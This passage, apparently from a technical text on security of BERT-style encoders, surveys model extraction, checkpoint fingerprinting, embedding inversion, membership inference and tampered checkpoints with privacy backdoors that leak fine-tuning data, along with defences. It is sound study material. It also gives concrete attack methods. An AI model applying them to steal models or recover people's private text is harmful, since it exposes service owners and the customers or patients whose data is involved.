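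Both guarantees cover only substitutions on the agreed list, so they don't apply if the customer rewrites the whole sentence or adds a web link. The list can also include substitutions that change the meaning. If it allows "riveting" to become "baffling", the certificate guarantees that the model will give both reviews the same label, even though they should get different ones.

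## Copying a deployed encoder and identifying its checkpoint

An attacker with a private copy of the bank's filter can try any number of wordings on it without the bank seeing them. Making such a copy from the filter's answers is called model extraction. A competitor might also want a copy, to avoid paying people to label thousands of messages.

### What the attacker still has to learn

The attacker sends texts to the service and trains a model on the outputs, which amounts to distillation without the permission of the teacher's owner. If the bank started from a public checkpoint $\theta_0$, the attacker can start there too. That checkpoint already handles English, so they only have to learn the bank's change $\Delta$ and its head.

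A frozen encoder leaves even less to learn, because the attacker can calculate the head's input $h(x)$ for any text $x$. With two labels, the filter's probabilities satisfy

$$\log\frac{p_1(x)}{p_2(x)} = (w_1-w_2)\cdot h(x) + (b_1-b_2)$$

For BERT-base, the right-hand side has 768 + 1 = 769 unknowns, and each answer gives one linear equation in them. *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models* (Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues, 2021) reports that a small number of ordinary queries is enough to copy a classifier with a frozen encoder very closely, and that the service can't distinguish this from normal use. If the victim has fine-tuned its encoder, $h(x)$ is only approximately right, but combining the algebra with ordinary training still improved on earlier attacks without more queries.

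Commercial services are exposed to related attacks. *From Models to Services* (2026), a review of attacks on rented models, describes how researchers recovered one layer of OpenAI's production text generators for less than $20. In the encoder experiments below, researchers attacked models they had trained themselves.

### Copying BERT with meaningless text

*Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs* (Krishna, Tomar and colleagues, 2019) fine-tunes BERT-large for four tasks and copies each model from its answers. The attacker starts from the public BERT-large and has none of the victim's training data.

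The queries were either strings of words drawn at random from Wikipedia's vocabulary or real Wikipedia text. For tasks that take two texts, one was built from the other. For MNLI, the second sentence repeated the first with three words replaced at random. For question answering, the question was a handful of words from the passage with a word such as "what" in front and a question mark at the end.

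SQuAD scores in the table are F1. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage. Agreement is how often the Wikipedia-trained copy gives the same answer as the victim on the task's normal test inputs. For SQuAD, agreement is also measured by F1.

| Task | Queries | Estimated cost | Victim | Copy, random words | Copy, Wikipedia | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 67,349 | $62 | 93.1 | 90.1 | 91.4 | 94.9 |
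| MNLI | 392,702 | $388 | 85.8 | 76.3 | 77.8 | 82.2 |
| SQuAD | 87,599 | $115 | 90.6 | 79.1 | 86.1 | 86.6 |
| BoolQ | 9,427 | $5 | 76.1 | Training failed | 66.8 | 72.5 |
| BoolQ, 50 times the queries | 471,350 | $516 | 76.1 | Not tested | 72.7 | 84.7 |

The sentiment classifier was easy to copy. Even with a tenth of the queries, the copy made using Wikipedia text scored 89.6%. The BoolQ copy cost only $5, but its accuracy is much less impressive, because always giving the more common answer would score 62.1%.

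Someone who wants to fool the victim needs a copy that makes the same mistakes, so agreement matters more to them than accuracy. These copies imitate the victim fairly well on normal questions, but on new queries of the same artificial kinds, agreement for SQuAD fell to 59.2 F1 with Wikipedia passages and 50.5 F1 with random words.

It's odd that meaningless text works at all. Krishna and colleagues trained five SQuAD models that differed only in their random seeds. The five mostly agreed on real questions (90.4 F1) but not on random-word ones (41.2). The random-word questions they did agree on made better training data than the rest, presumably because those answers reflect something all five had learned from the task. People can't see what that is, since three annotators who answered a sample of these questions matched the models' exact answers less than a quarter of the time, compared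 with 77% for real questions.

### Copies that start from another checkpoint

The attacker doesn't need the victim's exact checkpoint. A BERT-base copy reached 75.7% on MNLI with a BERT-base victim and 72.5% with a BERT-large victim, so matching helped even though BERT-large is the stronger model. A BERT-large copy of the BERT-base victim did better than either, at 76.3%. XLNet-large, which shares no weights with BERT, produced a more accurate copy of the BERT-large SQuAD model than BERT-large did (89.2 F1 against 86.1). Krishna and colleagues conclude that a stronger starting model matters more than a matching one.

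Having no pretrained encoder hurt far more. QANet, a small question-answering network, was also trained on the victim's answers. With real questions it scored 79.5 F1, so it could learn the task. With the Wikipedia queries it scored 58.9, about 20 points lower, while the BERT-large copy ended up only 4.5 points below its victim. QANet is also much smaller than BERT, so pretraining may not explain the whole difference. The result is still good evidence that public checkpoints make copying easy, and that a bank gains little protection by fine-tuning an unusual one.

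### Adversarial examples made on the copy

A matching checkpoint seems to matter more when the attacker uses the copy to find texts that fool the victim. He, Lyu and colleagues (*Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!*, 2021; a different He from the DeBERTa paper's) tested this on two sentiment and two topic classifiers. They queried the victims with other people's reviews or news articles, using as many queries as the victim had training examples. The cheapest copy took 7,098 queries, or about $7 at Google's prices, and scored 88.2%, while its victim scored 97.1%. A copy made with a tenth as many queries scored only 36.8%.

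They then used the copy's gradients to find the words that most influenced it, added typos to those words, and sent the altered texts to the victim. The victims misclassified 35.5% to 64.9% of these texts. Methods that use only a model's answers, such as TextFooler, reached 18.5% to 52.9% at best.

This comparison is weaker than it looks. Every method's success changes with the number of queries used to make the copy, so He and colleagues evidently prepared all the examples on copies. The gap is then the advantage of reading a copy's weights. The paper doesn't report how well typos prepared on an unrelated classifier would have worked, or whether human readers would still have given the altered texts their original labels.

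The results for different pairs of models, on news topics, are more useful:

| Victim | Copy starts from | Accuracy of the copy | Altered texts that fooled the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | BERT-large | 91.0% | 59.3% |
| BERT-large | BERT-base | 89.9% | 42.7% |
| BERT-base | BERT-base | 90.5% | 47.5% |
| BERT-base | BERT-large | 90.7% | 37.2% |
| RoBERTa-base | BERT-base | 89.5% | 36.4% |
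| RoBERTa-large | BERT-base | 89.7% | 27.7% |

The copy's accuracy barely changes from row to row, but its usefulness for attacking the victim varies. Against the BERT-large victim, the matching copy did 16.6 points better than the BERT-base copy, and against the BERT-base victim, the matching copy led by 10.3 points. The victim's robustness and tokenizer can't explain these gaps, because both are the same within each pair. These results support Guo and colleagues' claim about shared checkpoints better than the transfer experiments they cite. But the matching copies were also the same size as the victim, and the results come from one dataset.

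### Working out which checkpoint a service uses

An attacker therefore has some reason to find out which checkpoint the bank used. Matching the victim's encoder can help much more when that encoder is frozen, though the evidence comes from images. In *Pre-trained Encoder Inference*, Fu, Sun and colleagues (2024) copied a classifier for ten kinds of object, using 50,000 queries that returned only labels. A copy built on the victim's own encoder scored 89.4%, one built on a different, larger encoder scored 72.9%, and a network trained from scratch scored 15.8%. With BERT, copies built on a stronger encoder had beaten those built on a matching one. The results probably differ because the BERT victims' encoders had been fine-tuned, while this one was frozen.

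The main method for identifying an encoder also comes from image research. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning*, take an ordinary picture $x$ and a candidate encoder $F$, and search for an artificial picture that $F$ turns into nearly the same vector:

$$x' = \arg\min_{\tilde{x}} \big\lVert F(\tilde{x}) - F(x) \big\rVert_2$$

If the service uses $F$, its head receives almost the same vector for both pictures and usually gives them the same label. A different encoder usually produces two unrelated vectors. The outsider tests pairs made for each candidate encoder and picks the candidate whose pairs most often receive matching labels. This requires only the service's labels.

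Chen and colleagues identified the encoder behind all 126 classifiers they tested, using seven candidate encoders and 100 pairs per candidate. Fu and colleagues used a similar idea to identify 16 of 18, and gave no answer for the other two. The method is less reliable when the true encoder isn't among the candidates. Chen and colleagues wrongly named a candidate for 5 of 18 such classifiers, and for 5 of 36 that had been trained from scratch. Fine-tuning more of the encoder also generally lowered accuracy.

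A filter with two labels would also reveal less than these classifiers, because unrelated inputs often get the same label by chance. In one comparison, pairs made for the wrong encoder got the same label 66% to 86% of the time on a task that separates dogs from cats, and 4% to 13% of the time with 100 labels.

Chen and colleagues expect their strategy to work on BERT but left text to future work. Their search changes pixels gradually, and words can't be changed that way.

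For text, the evidence concerns search engines that use a public embedding model unchanged. Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte (2026), in *Embedding Inference Attack*, assume that an outsider sees only which three documents a query returns, without their order or scores. The outsider runs the same query through each candidate model and rules out those that return different documents. They tested 13 models, including all-MiniLM-L6-v2. Of 7,433 ordinary questions, 1,249 returned a different set of documents for each model, as did all eleven strings of random characters.

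To identify the model, the attacker must have the same documents as the search engine and include the right model among the candidates. Having the documents is plausible for a search engine over public web pages but not for one over the bank's internal manuals. If both conditions hold and the engine uses all-MiniLM-L6-v2 unchanged, the attacker can download the model rather than copy the deployed one.

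None of these studies identifies the checkpoint behind a fine-tuned text classifier. An attacker who wants to copy the bank's filter may not need to identify it, because so many developers start from the same few encoders that BERT or RoBERTa is a reasonable guess.

### Copying embedding services

Some companies sell access to private embedding models. *Watermarks for Embeddings-as-a-Service Large Language Models* (2025) names avoiding fees and setting up a cheaper rival as the main motives for copying them. Each query returns hundreds of numbers instead of a classifier's single label, which gives the copier much more to learn from.

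Raelijohn and colleagues summarise two attacks that copy text encoders. In 2023, Adam Dziedzic's team showed that sentence encoders are easy to copy from the vectors they return. In 2025, Tamber's team trained local BERT-based models on the output of commercial embedding services, and the models kept most of the services' search quality. The team had unrestricted access to the services, so the result doesn't show how well copying works under a tight query limit.

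### Using the same methods to trace ancestry

A publisher could use these identification methods to find out who built on its model, and a bank that rents a filter could check whether the filter descends from a checkpoint with a known backdoor. Chen and colleagues tested the second use on images. They planted backdoors in three encoders and built classifiers on the clean and altered versions. With six candidates to choose from, their method identified the right encoder for 19 of 27 classifiers with a backdoored ancestor and 15 of 27 with a clean one. This is well above chance but too unreliable to justify an accusation. The task is hard because each backdoored encoder differed only slightly from its clean version.

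*Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) tested whether the number of tokens a service counts in a prompt reveals a text generator's family. The test was perfect on the models used to develop it. On new models, it could be applied to only half of the cases, and among those it recognised only half of the related pairs. Token counts are unreliable for encoders too, since Ettin uses ModernBERT's tokenizer but none of its weights. An investigator who has both models' files can compare the weights directly, which should be far more reliable.

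### Defences and how they fail

The simplest defence is to return only labels. This hardly hinders copying. Krishna and colleagues' Wikipedia copies lost less than one point on each of the three tasks where they tried it. But in He and colleagues' tests, it reduced the share of altered texts that fooled the victim by 8 to 15 points. It also withholds the probabilities used in the equation for frozen encoders. The bank should probably return only labels anyway, since customers rarely need to know how likely their message was to be a complaint.

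Adding random noise to the probabilities can leave customers with a less accurate model than the thief's. Enough noise to disrupt copying cut one sentiment classifier's accuracy from 85.5% to 63.2%, while the copy trained on its noisy answers scored 82.7%. The errors differ from one query to the next, so training probably averages them out.

A service can also look for suspicious queries. Krishna and colleagues trained a detector that recognised about 99% of their artificial MNLI and SQuAD queries, but only 87.4% of real MNLI examples with the words shuffled. The detector wouldn't help against someone who sends genuine reviews, as He and colleagues did. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) instead looks at a series of requests together, because each one may seem normal alone. This suits the bank, because few customers send thousands of messages, but an attacker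 could spread the queries over many accounts.

Watermarks may help to prove copying, though they don't prevent it. In Krishna and colleagues' version, the service deliberately gives a wrong answer to one query in a thousand and keeps a record of these errors. After ten training passes on the marked MNLI answers, a copy repeated 87.2% of the errors, compared with 2.8% for a copy trained on unmarked answers. The owner can check for the errors only if the thief offers the copy to the public. Krishna and colleagues point out that the thief could remove the watermark by training the copy further on different queries.

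Developers of watermarks for embedding services have had to keep revising them. If a text contains certain words, an early scheme shifts its vector in a secret direction, and a copy of the service learns to do the same. *From Essence to Defense* (2025), which proposes a watermark that depends on a text's meaning, cites two successors to this scheme. WARDEN uses several secret directions. WET transforms every vector, because attackers could weaken the earlier marks by paraphrasing their queries.

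A search engine can make its embedding model harder to identify by withholding documents that aren't similar enough to the query. In Raelijohn and colleagues' tests, a similarity threshold of 0.5 made all the random strings useless for identifying the model and cut the number of revealing questions from 1,249 to 580. With all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the share of relevant documents found fell from 97% to 93%. A threshold of 0.6 left 194 revealing questions but lowered that share to 82%.

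## Recovering private text from embeddings and models

Knowing which embedding model a search engine uses is most useful to someone who already has the engine's embeddings. Suppose the bank keeps customer messages on its own servers but stores their embeddings with an outside company. The company holds only lists of numbers, which the bank may assume nobody can read.

An attacker can recover a message from its stored embedding, some of the pretraining text from a published checkpoint, and the bank's labelled training messages from its fine-tuned filter. A defence against one of these leaks often does nothing to prevent the others.

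### From lists of words to whole sentences

Congzheng Song and Ananth Raghunathan showed in 2020 that sentence embeddings reveal roughly half to two-thirds of the words in a text, but not their order. An attacker might learn that a bank message contains "refused" and "loan", but not who refused whom. In the same year, Xudong Pan and colleagues used BERT embeddings of patients' medical descriptions to infer the affected part of the body with about 75% accuracy.

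Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, set out to recover the full text. If $\phi$ is the encoder and $e$ the stolen embedding, the attacker wants the text whose own embedding is closest to $e$:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_{x} \cos\big(\phi(x),\, e\big)$$

Nobody can try every text, because 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000 allow about $10^{143}$ combinations. Their method, Vec2Text, searches by correcting its own guesses. One text generator turns the embedding into a first guess, $x^{(0)}$. The attacker embeds that guess with the same encoder. A second generator then receives both embeddings, the difference between them and the guess itself, and writes a better version:

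$$x^{(t+1)} \sim p\big(x \mid e,\; x^{(t)},\; \phi(x^{(t)})\big)$$

In one example, the hidden text was a sentence about a German glass artist that gave his date and place of birth. The first guess had his name and country right but the wrong birth date and town. The second had the right year, the third differed from the original by one comma, and the fourth was exact.

Embedding each guess is essential. After 50 rounds, a version with this feedback recovered 52% of 32-token texts exactly, compared with 4.2% without it. The best results came from also keeping several candidate corrections in each round and continuing with those whose embeddings were closest to $e$.

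The table shows how recovery changes with length. GTR-base is a search encoder built on Google's T5 model, and ada-002 is an OpenAI embedding service. The last column is an F1 score for the overlap between recovered and original tokens.

| Text | Embedding model | Average tokens | Recovered exactly | Token overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from Quora | ada-002 | 16 | 66% | 99 |
| Wikipedia passages | GTR-base | 32 | 92% | 99 |
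| Web passages | ada-002 | 32 | 61% | 96 |
| Web passages | ada-002 | 81 | 8% | 84 |
| News articles | ada-002 | 128 | Not reported | 52 |

An embedding can store far more bits than a short text needs. Choosing one of 30,000 tokens takes about 15 bits, so 32 tokens need at most 480 bits, while an embedding of 768 32-bit numbers holds 24,576. Exact recovery becomes rare for longer texts, but an attacker would still recover most of the words in an 81-token message.

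Attackers can often recover names from embeddings. Morris and colleagues embedded 32-token hospital notes, each containing an invented patient name, and recovered 89% of the full names but only 26% of the notes exactly. Some names came out slightly wrong, such as "Arpson" for "Arntson".

### Replications and newer embedding models

Seputis and Langerak (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, repeated the experiments with the published attack models. They exactly recovered 94% of the 32-token Wikipedia passages and 8.1% of the 81-token web passages, reproducing the main results. Their scores were clearly lower than the originals on several unfamiliar collections, including the news articles.

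They also found that an attack model works best on texts of the length it was trained for. The published model for ada-002, trained on texts of up to 128 tokens, recovered only 4.8% of 32-token passages. The original 61% came from a separate model that Morris and colleagues never released. An attacker who doesn't know how long the stolen texts are may therefore need several attack models.

Although it was not trained on passwords, the same ada-002 attack recovered 36% of easy passwords, 22% of medium ones and 4% of hard ones, while the GTR attack recovered none.

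In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained the attack on two newer commercial models and tested it on texts of 60 to 80 characters. With only five rounds of correction, it recovered 24.5% of general instructions and 47.4% of health-related ones from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, ignoring capitalization. The corresponding figures for GTR-base were 11.1% and 14.8%. These results come from one training run per model. The health instructions may also be easier to recover because many follow the same pattern, such as asking for the symptoms of a condition.

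GTE-base, an embedding model built on BERT, seems somewhat harder to invert than GTR. In *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) applied Vec2Text to both models with texts of up to 32 tokens and measured a token overlap of 76 for GTE and 87 for GTR. They suggest the gap may be because the attack's generators start from T5, as GTR does. An attack built on BERT might do better on GTE.

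Storing a vector for every token isn't a safe alternative, since *ctELM* (2026) cites work that recovered text from BERT's token vectors.

Sharing a checkpoint helps this attacker more directly than it helps most others. Vec2Text needs millions of pairs of texts and embeddings for training, and it needs the encoder to check each guess. If the bank uses all-MiniLM-L6-v2 unchanged, the attacker can download it and produce the pairs for almost nothing. The trained attack model would also work on the stored vectors of every other system that uses the same file unchanged.

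### Vectors from an unknown encoder

A private encoder may protect a bank less than it expects, because two newer attacks need much less preparation. Raelijohn and colleagues summarise both. ALGEN, from 2025, needs only a few leaked vectors and learns a matrix that maps them into the space of the attacker's own encoder. Zero2Text, from 2026, has a language model propose sentences and needs no leaked vectors for its preparation. However, both attacks require queries to the victim's encoder.

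Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, removed that requirement too. Their attacker has stolen vectors but doesn't know which encoder produced them and can't query it. The attacker knows only something general about the texts, such as that they are in English. The method, vec2vec, relies on the idea that different encoders arrange meanings in similar patterns, even though the numbers look unrelated.

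Let $u_i$ be the stolen vectors and $v_i$ vectors that the attacker makes from other texts with a known encoder. Vec2vec trains a translator $F$ from the unknown space to the known one, and a translator $G$ back. A separate network tries to tell translated vectors from real ones, and the translators train to defeat it. This alone could put every vector in a plausible but wrong place, so two further losses constrain the translation:

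$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cycle}} = \lVert G(F(u)) - u\rVert^2 + \lVert F(G(v)) - v\rVert^2$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pairs}} = \sum_{i,j}\big(u_i \cdot u_j - F(u_i)\cdot F(u_j)\big)^2 + \sum_{i,j}\big(v_i \cdot v_j - G(v_i)\cdot G(v_j)\big)^2$$

The cycle loss trains the translator to return a vector to its starting point after translating it to the other encoder's space and back. The pair loss keeps the vectors of similar texts similar after translation. In an ablation on one pair of encoders, removing either loss left a translator that matched almost nothing.

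Jha and colleagues tested a translation by finding its nearest neighbour among 8,192 vectors from the target encoder and checking whether that neighbour represented the same text. The table gives the share of correct matches. GTE, E5 and Stella use BERT's architecture, and Granite uses RoBERTa's.

| Stolen vectors → known encoder | Familiar text, no translation | Familiar text, translated | Clinical notes, translated |
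|---|---|---|---|
| GTE → Stella | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GTE → E5 | 100% | 99% | 54% |
| GTE → GTR | 0% | 91% | 12% |
| Granite → GTR | 0% | 99% | 60% |

Even without translation, vectors from GTE matched those from Stella and E5, although different teams had trained the models. Jha and colleagues attribute this to the shared backbone. The most likely explanation is that all three models derive from BERT's published weights, because two networks that started from different random values would not be expected to use the same coordinates. An attacker who guesses the wrong BERT-based model may therefore still be able to use it.

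The attack needs a lot of data when the encoders are unrelated. With 50,000 stolen GTE vectors, the match rate to GTR was 81%, but with 10,000 it was 1%. The training texts for both encoders also came from the same collection, which real attackers couldn't arrange. The clinical notes differ from that collection, so they are probably a better guide to how the attack would work on a bank's messages.

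Inverting the translated vectors also recovered less text than Vec2Text recovers from a known encoder. Jha and colleagues ran a training-free inversion method on translated vectors of 50 Enron emails. GPT-4o judged that the output revealed something about as many as 80% of the emails, depending on the pair of encoders. One email to "John" about a list of trades came out as a vague sentence about future transactions and "John G". The method recovered topics and some names, but fell well short of the original text. Hiding the encoder's identity is therefore a weak defence for the topics customers write about, though it protects their exact words better. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) uses linear transformations for the same alignment.

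### Noise, rounding and access control

The standard defence adds a little random noise to each embedding before storing it. In Morris and colleagues' test on GTR, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 lowered average search quality only from 0.302 to 0.296, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The same noise cut the attack's BLEU score, which measures matching word sequences on a scale of 0 to 100, from 80.4 to 10.3. Ten times as much noise, however, made search useless.

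That attacker hadn't prepared for noise, but training Vec2Text on noisy vectors helps only a little, because the defended service also adds fresh noise when the attacker embeds a guess. The difference between the target vector and the guess vector then contains noise from both, and noise makes up a growing share of that difference as the guess improves.

Wang and colleagues therefore clean the vectors before inverting them. They assume that the attacker never sees a clean embedding. Let $y$ be a noisy vector with $d$ numbers, $\sigma$ the size of the noise and $h$ the cleaning network. The network trains on

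$$\mathcal{L}(y) = \lVert h(y) - y\rVert^2 + 2\sigma^2\, \mathrm{div}\, h(y) - d\sigma^2$$

The first term keeps the output near the vector that the attacker observed. The second penalises a network whose output follows every small change in its input, as it would if it copied the noise. Averaged over the noise, this loss equals the squared distance to the clean vector, so the network can learn to approach a target it has never seen. The BLEU scores show how much text it recovers:

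| Vectors and attack | GTR | GTE (BERT-based) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean vectors, Vec2Text | 62.5 | 43.9 |
| Noisy vectors, Vec2Text trained on clean ones | 13.5 | 8.5 |
| Noisy vectors, Vec2Text trained on noisy ones | 19.2 | 12.5 |
| Noisy vectors, with the cleaning network | 48.8 | 31.5 |

Morris and colleagues had found this noise level effective, so their defence now looks much weaker. A bank that adds noise to a public encoder's output would be even worse off, because the attacker can download the encoder and compute clean vectors for any text.

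Rounding the vectors is an alternative to adding noise. Seputis and Langerak stored each number in 8 bits, which changed search quality by at most 0.005 on five collections. The attack's BLEU score fell from 59.1 to 19.0 on one of these collections, but only from 35.9 to 27.3 on Quora. They used attack models trained on unrounded vectors, so these results have the same weakness as the early tests of noise.

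*Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) describes a defence that multiplies all the vectors by a secret factor, and criticises such methods because the altered vectors still carry the text's meaning. If the factor is a single number, an attacker can remove it by rescaling every vector to length 1.

*Towards Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model* (2026) reports that inversion failed against a Llama-based encoder that combines tokens in groups of four and adds noise. But the attack was training-free, and in Wang and colleagues' tests a training-free attack also recovered almost no exact text from noisy single vectors. An attack trained to recover text would be a better test.

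Restricting who can read the vectors doesn't reduce search quality. Elaasar and Lopes recommend access controls for stored embeddings, and Morris and colleagues say embeddings need the same protection as the text itself. For the bank, this means treating the storage company as if it held the messages.

### What a checkpoint reveals about its pretraining text

Google trained BERT on Wikipedia and published novels, so leaks of its pretraining text would hardly matter. The risk is greater for an encoder trained on private records, such as Emily Alsentzer's clinical model, although patients' names had been removed from the hospital notes used to train it.

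In *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?* (2021), Eric Lehman and colleagues tested the risk of leaving patients' names in the notes. They inserted invented names, pretrained BERT on the notes and tried to recover which patient had which condition. In one approach, they gave the model a sentence with a patient's name and a blank for the illness. Their simple methods recovered nothing meaningful, though they warned that more sophisticated ones might. Seputis and Langerak overstate this work when they cite it as evidence that attackers can extract sensitive data.

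Fatemehsadat Mireshghallah and colleagues (2022) reached a more worrying conclusion in *Quantifying Privacy Risks of Masked Language Models Using Membership Inference Attacks*. They gave the attacker a complete note and asked only whether the model had trained on it. Earlier attacks answered yes if the model predicted the note's hidden words well, but any medical model does well on a routine note. Mireshghallah and colleagues compared the model with a reference model that had not trained on the notes:

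$$s(x) = \mathcal{L}(x;\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \mathcal{L}(x;\theta)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on hidden words, and a high score suggests that $x$ was in the training data. Suppose a routine note has a loss of 1.0 on the suspect model and 1.1 on the reference, while an unusual note has losses of 2.5 and 4.0. An attack that uses only the suspect model's loss would pick the routine note, while one that compares the two models would pick the unusual note, because the suspect model predicts it far better than the reference does.

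This raised the attack's AUC from 0.66 to 0.90. AUC is the probability that a random training note scores higher than a random note from outside the training set, so guessing gives 0.5. At a 1% false alarm rate, the new attack was 51 times as powerful as the earlier one.

The two results are compatible because they rest on different definitions of a leak. Lehman's attacker had to learn a new fact, while Mireshghallah's already had the note. Confirming that a note was in a hospital's data can still harm a patient, since it reveals where they were treated, but an attacker who has the full note already knows most of what it could reveal. There is good evidence that encoders memorise traces of individual texts, but much weaker evidence that anyone can extract an unknown text from an honestly trained encoder.

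### Checkpoints that store fine-tuning examples

In *Privacy Backdoors*, Shanglun Feng and Florian Tramèr show that a dishonest publisher can alter a checkpoint so that fine-tuning writes individual examples from the developer's own data into the model's weights.

The basic trap is a single unit in the network, with weights $w$ and a constant $b$. Its output is $h = \max(0,\, w \cdot x + b)$, and the attacker sets $b$ so that very few inputs $x$ make it positive. If one input does, a training step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the unit to

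$$w' = w - \eta\, g\, x, \qquad b' = b - \eta\, g$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $h$. The attacker knows the original values, so anyone who gives them the fine-tuned weights also gives them the input:

$$x = \frac{w' - w}{b' - b}$$

If the input is $(0.9, 0.1)$ and $\eta g = 2$, the weights change by $(-1.8, -0.2)$ and the constant changes by $-2$. Dividing the weight changes by the change in the constant gives the input, $(0.9, 0.1)$.

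Thousands of later training steps would normally blur this record, so the trap has to close after one use. A large positive $g$ lowers the unit's output so far that later inputs don't activate it. To get one, the attacker amplifies the trap's signal until it pushes the classifier towards an arbitrary label. If that label is wrong, $g$ is positive and the trap closes. With $C$ labels, this happens with probability about $1 - 1/C$. A trap would close 98% of the time with 50 labels, but only half the time in the bank's two-label filter. The bank's filter is therefore a poor target, because traps that stay open can ruin the model.

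BERT needs a more complex design, because a trap for single tokens would collect stray words from different messages. Feng and Tramèr reserve part of each token's vector for its identity, its position and an average over the whole text. They then set a group of traps, one for each position, to respond to the same text.

The researchers tested simple image networks, an image transformer and BERT-base. They fine-tuned the altered BERT on 5,452 questions with 50 labels and recovered several questions almost word for word, including "how is easter sunday's date determined?". Other recovered questions had stray words at the end or were mixtures of questions. The altered BERT's accuracy was 78%. The main results don't give the accuracy of an unaltered BERT, but altering the image transformer reduced its accuracy from 95.0% to 82.6%, which a careful developer might notice.

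The attack depends on several other conditions:

- The victim fine-tunes all the weights. Feng and Tramèr left methods that train only a few parameters to future work.
- The victim uses plain gradient descent. Adam, the usual choice for BERT, rescales each weight's step separately, so the simple division above would no longer return the input.
- The attacker obtains the fine-tuned weights, for example because the victim publishes them.
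- The attacker can estimate how often the traps will respond. The experimenters used the victim's own data to set this, as a stand-in for similar public data.

An attacker who can only query the finished model can do less. Feng and Tramèr designed a trap that reveals with certainty whether the victim trained on one chosen text. They also recovered an image from a small network with fewer than 10,000 queries, but they had to feed the network arbitrary numbers, which a service that accepts only text doesn't allow.

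Two other teams, led by Yuxin Wen and Ruixuan Liu, published related attacks in 2024. Wen's team poisons a checkpoint so that models built on it reveal more about which examples they were trained on. The attacker only needs to query the model, so this is easier than reading examples from the weights. But it exposes much less, because it works only on texts the attacker already has.

### What differential privacy covers

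Differential privacy limits how much any single training example can affect the finished model. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in one example, and $M$ a training procedure that includes some randomness. For every set $O$ of possible models, the procedure must satisfy

$$\Pr[M(D) \in O] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[M(D') \in O] + \delta$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives more protection, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure. Ignoring $\delta$, an attacker who thinks there is a 50% chance that the bank trained on a certain message can become at most 73% sure if $\varepsilon$ is 1, and at most 99.97% sure if $\varepsilon$ is 8.

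The usual method, DP-SGD, caps the length of each example's gradient and adds random noise to the sum before every update. The guarantee holds for any checkpoint the bank starts from, including a tampered one. Many developers choose a large $\varepsilon$ because they expect real attacks to achieve far less than the theory allows. Feng and Tramèr show that a tampered checkpoint removes this safety margin. In their tests on image networks with mostly frozen weights, an attacker who saw only the final model came close to the theoretical maximum. They conclude that $\varepsilon$ values above about 8 are unsafe if the developer doesn't trust the checkpoint's publisher.

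*Privacy in Large Language Models* warns that current methods make a model significantly less useful, though the loss can be moderate for encoders. Da Yu and colleagues reported in 2021 that RoBERTa-large scored 87.8% on MNLI with $\varepsilon = 6.7$, against 90.2% without privacy. But the bank has 10,000 training examples, compared with almost 400,000 in MNLI, so the noise would be larger relative to what the model learns from them, and accuracy would probably fall further. An $\varepsilon$ of 6.7 is also only a little below the range that Feng and Tramèr call unsafe.

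The guarantee applies to one example at a time. If a customer has sent the bank forty complaints, or several messages mention the same account number, the protection for that customer or number is much weaker than the $\varepsilon$ guarantee for a single message. Private fine-tuning also can't protect the publisher's pretraining text, because the checkpoint already contains whatever it memorised. Nor does it protect messages that arrive after training. Even an encoder trained with perfect privacy turns each new message into a vector, and someone who steals that vector can try to invert it.
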